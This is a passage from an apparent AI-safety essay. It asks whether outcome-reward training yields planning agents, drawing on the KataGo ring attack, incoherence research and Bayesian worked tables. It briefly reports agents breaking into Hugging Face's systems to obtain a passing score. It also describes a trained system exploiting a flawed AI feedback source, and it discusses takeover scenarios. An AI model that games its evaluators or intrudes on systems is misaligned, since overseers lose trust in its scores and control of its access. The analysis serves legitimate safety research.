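The full KataGo program plans and still has this simple weakness, so the weakness doesn't show that KataGo's network fails to plan. It therefore doesn't support the reply that policy gradient might be worse than AlphaZero's method at producing planners. That reply starts from the premise that AlphaZero's method should be especially good at producing them, because the network has a real planner to imitate, and treats the weakness as evidence that even this method failed.

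### What would count against the claim

People who expect outcome reward to produce planners usually expect the tendency to grow as tasks become longer and more varied, so they can dismiss the Go result on the grounds that the game is too narrow. Evan Hubinger's argument, for example, is about long tasks in the real world, and no firm prediction about Go follows from it.

This defence is reasonable, but Hubinger and his co-authors used Go and chess in their 2019 paper as examples of games varied enough to favour search. In their toy model, search has the advantage once there are enough kinds of situation, but nobody has counted how many kinds Go has in the relevant sense. A defender could therefore decide whether Go has enough after seeing whether a network plans. It would also be inconsistent to count look-ahead in a chess network as support for the claim while dismissing the Go defeat because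 board games are too simple.

A better test would be to follow one pretrained model as developers train it with outcome reward on increasingly long and varied tasks. Researchers could save copies during training and edit their representations of future outcomes, as they did with the Sokoban agents, to see how much the model's choices depend on them. They could also block the model's usual method and see whether it achieves the same outcome another way. If the claim is right, later copies should rely more on these representations and be better at finding other methods. If task scores kept rising while both measures stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

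The researchers would also need a comparison model trained by prediction on equally varied material. If that model planned just as much, outcome reward would still produce planners, but it wouldn't favour them more than prediction does.

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) makes nearly the opposite prediction. He regards acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal as an extremely strong constraint, and expects it to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more intelligent and therefore more complex. He concludes that human-level AI is unlikely to lead to the superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal.

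The incoherence measure that Hägele and colleagues developed could help test this claim, but not on its own. RobertM points out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a broken model which always gives the same answer is extremely coherent by this definition. A test must therefore measure what a system can achieve as well as how consistent its errors are. Sohl-Dickstein's view would gain support if agents became better at long tasks but the attempts that still failed scattered towards more and more different goals. Scattered mistakes on the way to one stable goal would not count against planning.

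### Harm from brittle systems

Even if the Go result did show that outcome reward produces brittle agents, those agents could still do a great deal of harm. Wang and colleagues give the examples of automated financial trading and self-driving cars, where a failure like KataGo's could have serious consequences whether or not the system plans.

Brittleness might still limit what a system with harmful goals could do. A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* gives the usual reply that a system could take over the world without being able to withstand every attack by someone who can examine its inner workings. It would need only some resistance to attackers without that access.

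The post's writer answers that the argument doesn't depend on anyone using such an attack to stop the system. The writer takes poor robustness as a hint, not proof, that deep learning falls short of human thinking in some basic way that would cause other problems too. If so, such systems would pose less risk, though perhaps still some, and the most dramatic takeover scenarios would be much less convincing.

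The strength of this answer depends on the evidence that the weakness matters outside deliberate attacks. KataGo provides little, because people used it for years without finding the ring attack, and its ordinary play remained far better than any human's. A system with similar blind spots could be very effective until someone found one of them.

Another commenter suggests that people could use such blind spots as a last resort to stop a superintelligent system. They would have to find a weakness beforehand, though, and make sure it still worked each time developers retrained the system.

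Brittleness in one AI system can also make another more dangerous. Tseng (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, considers proposals in which one AI system provides the feedback that trains another. If the system giving feedback has weaknesses like KataGo's, the system being trained can earn higher scores by exploiting them than by doing the intended task. It could then learn to pursue the wrong objective competently.

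The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems also show why robustness and goal-directedness need separate tests. They were wrong about how OpenAI would score them, but they still broke in to try to get a passing score.

### Other uses of the Go result

*Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* calls the Go result some evidence against the scaling hypothesis, the idea that making deep learning systems larger and training them for longer would be enough to reach human-level general intelligence. It suggests that something important may be missing from deep learning. A commenter reads this as partly an argument about how many examples a system needs, and says some people expect that problem to disappear as models grow.

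The explainer's writer counts the result against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to learn the same basic concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. The writer had expected any superhuman program to learn Go's few basic concepts properly, but wasn't sure how much the result counted against the hypothesis. KataGo might have nearly the right concept, with one or two errors that training could fix, or attackers might always be able to find another error. Later work makes the second, more worrying possibility look likelier, since new attacks succeeded even after nine rounds of training against earlier ones.

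Commenters on the explainer disagree about what this shows. One considers it serious evidence against the hypothesis, because KataGo learned a concept that matches liberties in almost all normal play but isn't quite the same. KataGo's creator, David Wu, replies that normal games provide little training signal to distinguish the two concepts. Another commenter has the opposite intuition. The explainer's writer proposes that someone might see it that way because people can describe the exploit in terms of live groups and capturing races, which would suggest that the programs had more or less found the human concepts.

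This dispute matters for planning because a consequentialist planner needs concepts that predict results accurately. If a program can learn a subtly wrong concept in a game with so few concepts, a planner trained on messier tasks could easily learn many wrong ones. Such errors are consistent with a planner that has patchy judgement, and they give little reason to expect no planning at all.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies beyond Go. Scientific American asked whether the attack was a one-off or pointed to a fundamental weakness in other seemingly superhuman systems. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they think their success suggests that many other systems are vulnerable. But they acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and they recommend testing the attack on strong programs in other games. Tseng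 and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks than in Go. These conclusions all concern robustness or learned concepts, and none compares outcome reward with predictive pretraining.

### A worked example

We can use Bayes' rule to see how the Go defeat and the evidence of look-ahead might combine. We start with a probability for each hypothesis and multiply it by the likelihood, which is how probable the observation would be if that hypothesis were true. We then divide each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1. The numbers in this example are illustrative rather than measured.

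| | Robust planner | Planner with patchy judgement | Pure heuristic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the Go defeat | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Probability after the Go defeat | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Likelihood of internal look-ahead | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability after both | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

For the robust planner, the product is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. The products for the patchy planner and the heuristic system are 0.24 and 0.18, so the total is 0.44. Dividing 0.02 by 0.44 gives about 0.05. The three probabilities in that row add up to 1.01 because of rounding.

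With these numbers, the Go defeat is strong evidence against a robust planner, because it is 12 times as likely if the planner has patchy judgement. It only weakly favours a heuristic system over a patchy planner, because it is 1.5 times as likely for the heuristic system. Look-ahead is stronger evidence for distinguishing these two, and it favours the patchy planner, because it is eight times as likely for a patchy planner as for a heuristic system.

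People who disagree about the arguments above would choose different inputs:

| Change to the example | Robust, patchy and heuristic after the Go defeat | Robust, patchy and heuristic after both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05, 0.55, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.84, 0.08 |
| A robust planner has a 0.30 chance of such a defeat | 0.22, 0.44, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.60, 0.06 |
| A heuristic system has a 0.50 chance of showing look-ahead | 0.05, 0.55, 0.41 | 0.06, 0.64, 0.30 |
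| Starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.01, 0.25, 0.74 | 0.02, 0.71, 0.27 |
| Starting probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.23, 0.51, 0.26 | 0.32, 0.64, 0.04 |

Someone who thinks that unlimited practice would expose weaknesses in almost any player might choose the 0.30 chance of defeat. Someone who doubts that the experiments can distinguish planning from very good heuristics might choose the 0.50 chance of look-ahead. With both observations included, the patchy planner is more likely than not in every row, but its probability ranges from 0.60 to 0.84.

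The result also depends on not counting the same evidence twice. Ring attacks defeat both KataGo and Leela Zero, but both programs use AlphaZero's method and make the same mistake about rings. Once we know KataGo has the weakness, finding it in Leela Zero is much less surprising, so the second defeat should change the probabilities far less. If we treated the two defeats as independent, with the original likelihoods for each, the probability would be 0.53 for the heuristic system and 0.47 for the patchy planner before we considered look-ahead.

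A more serious problem is that the two observations come from different systems. The Go defeat involves KataGo, while the evidence of look-ahead comes from a chess network and agents that solve Sokoban puzzles. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network looks ahead or tried the ring attack on a Sokoban agent. Combining the observations makes sense only if the hypotheses are about what this broad kind of training usually produces and the systems are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to the others.

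This assumption makes a large difference. If we use only the Go defeat as evidence, the robust planner has a probability of 0.05. If we use only look-ahead, the robust planner has a probability of 0.51, the patchy planner 0.46 and the heuristic system 0.03.

Someone interested mainly in language-model agents should give both observations less weight, because neither comes from a language model. A simple way to halve their weight is to take the square root of every likelihood. This gives probabilities of 0.20 for the robust planner, 0.66 for the patchy planner and 0.14 for the heuristic system.
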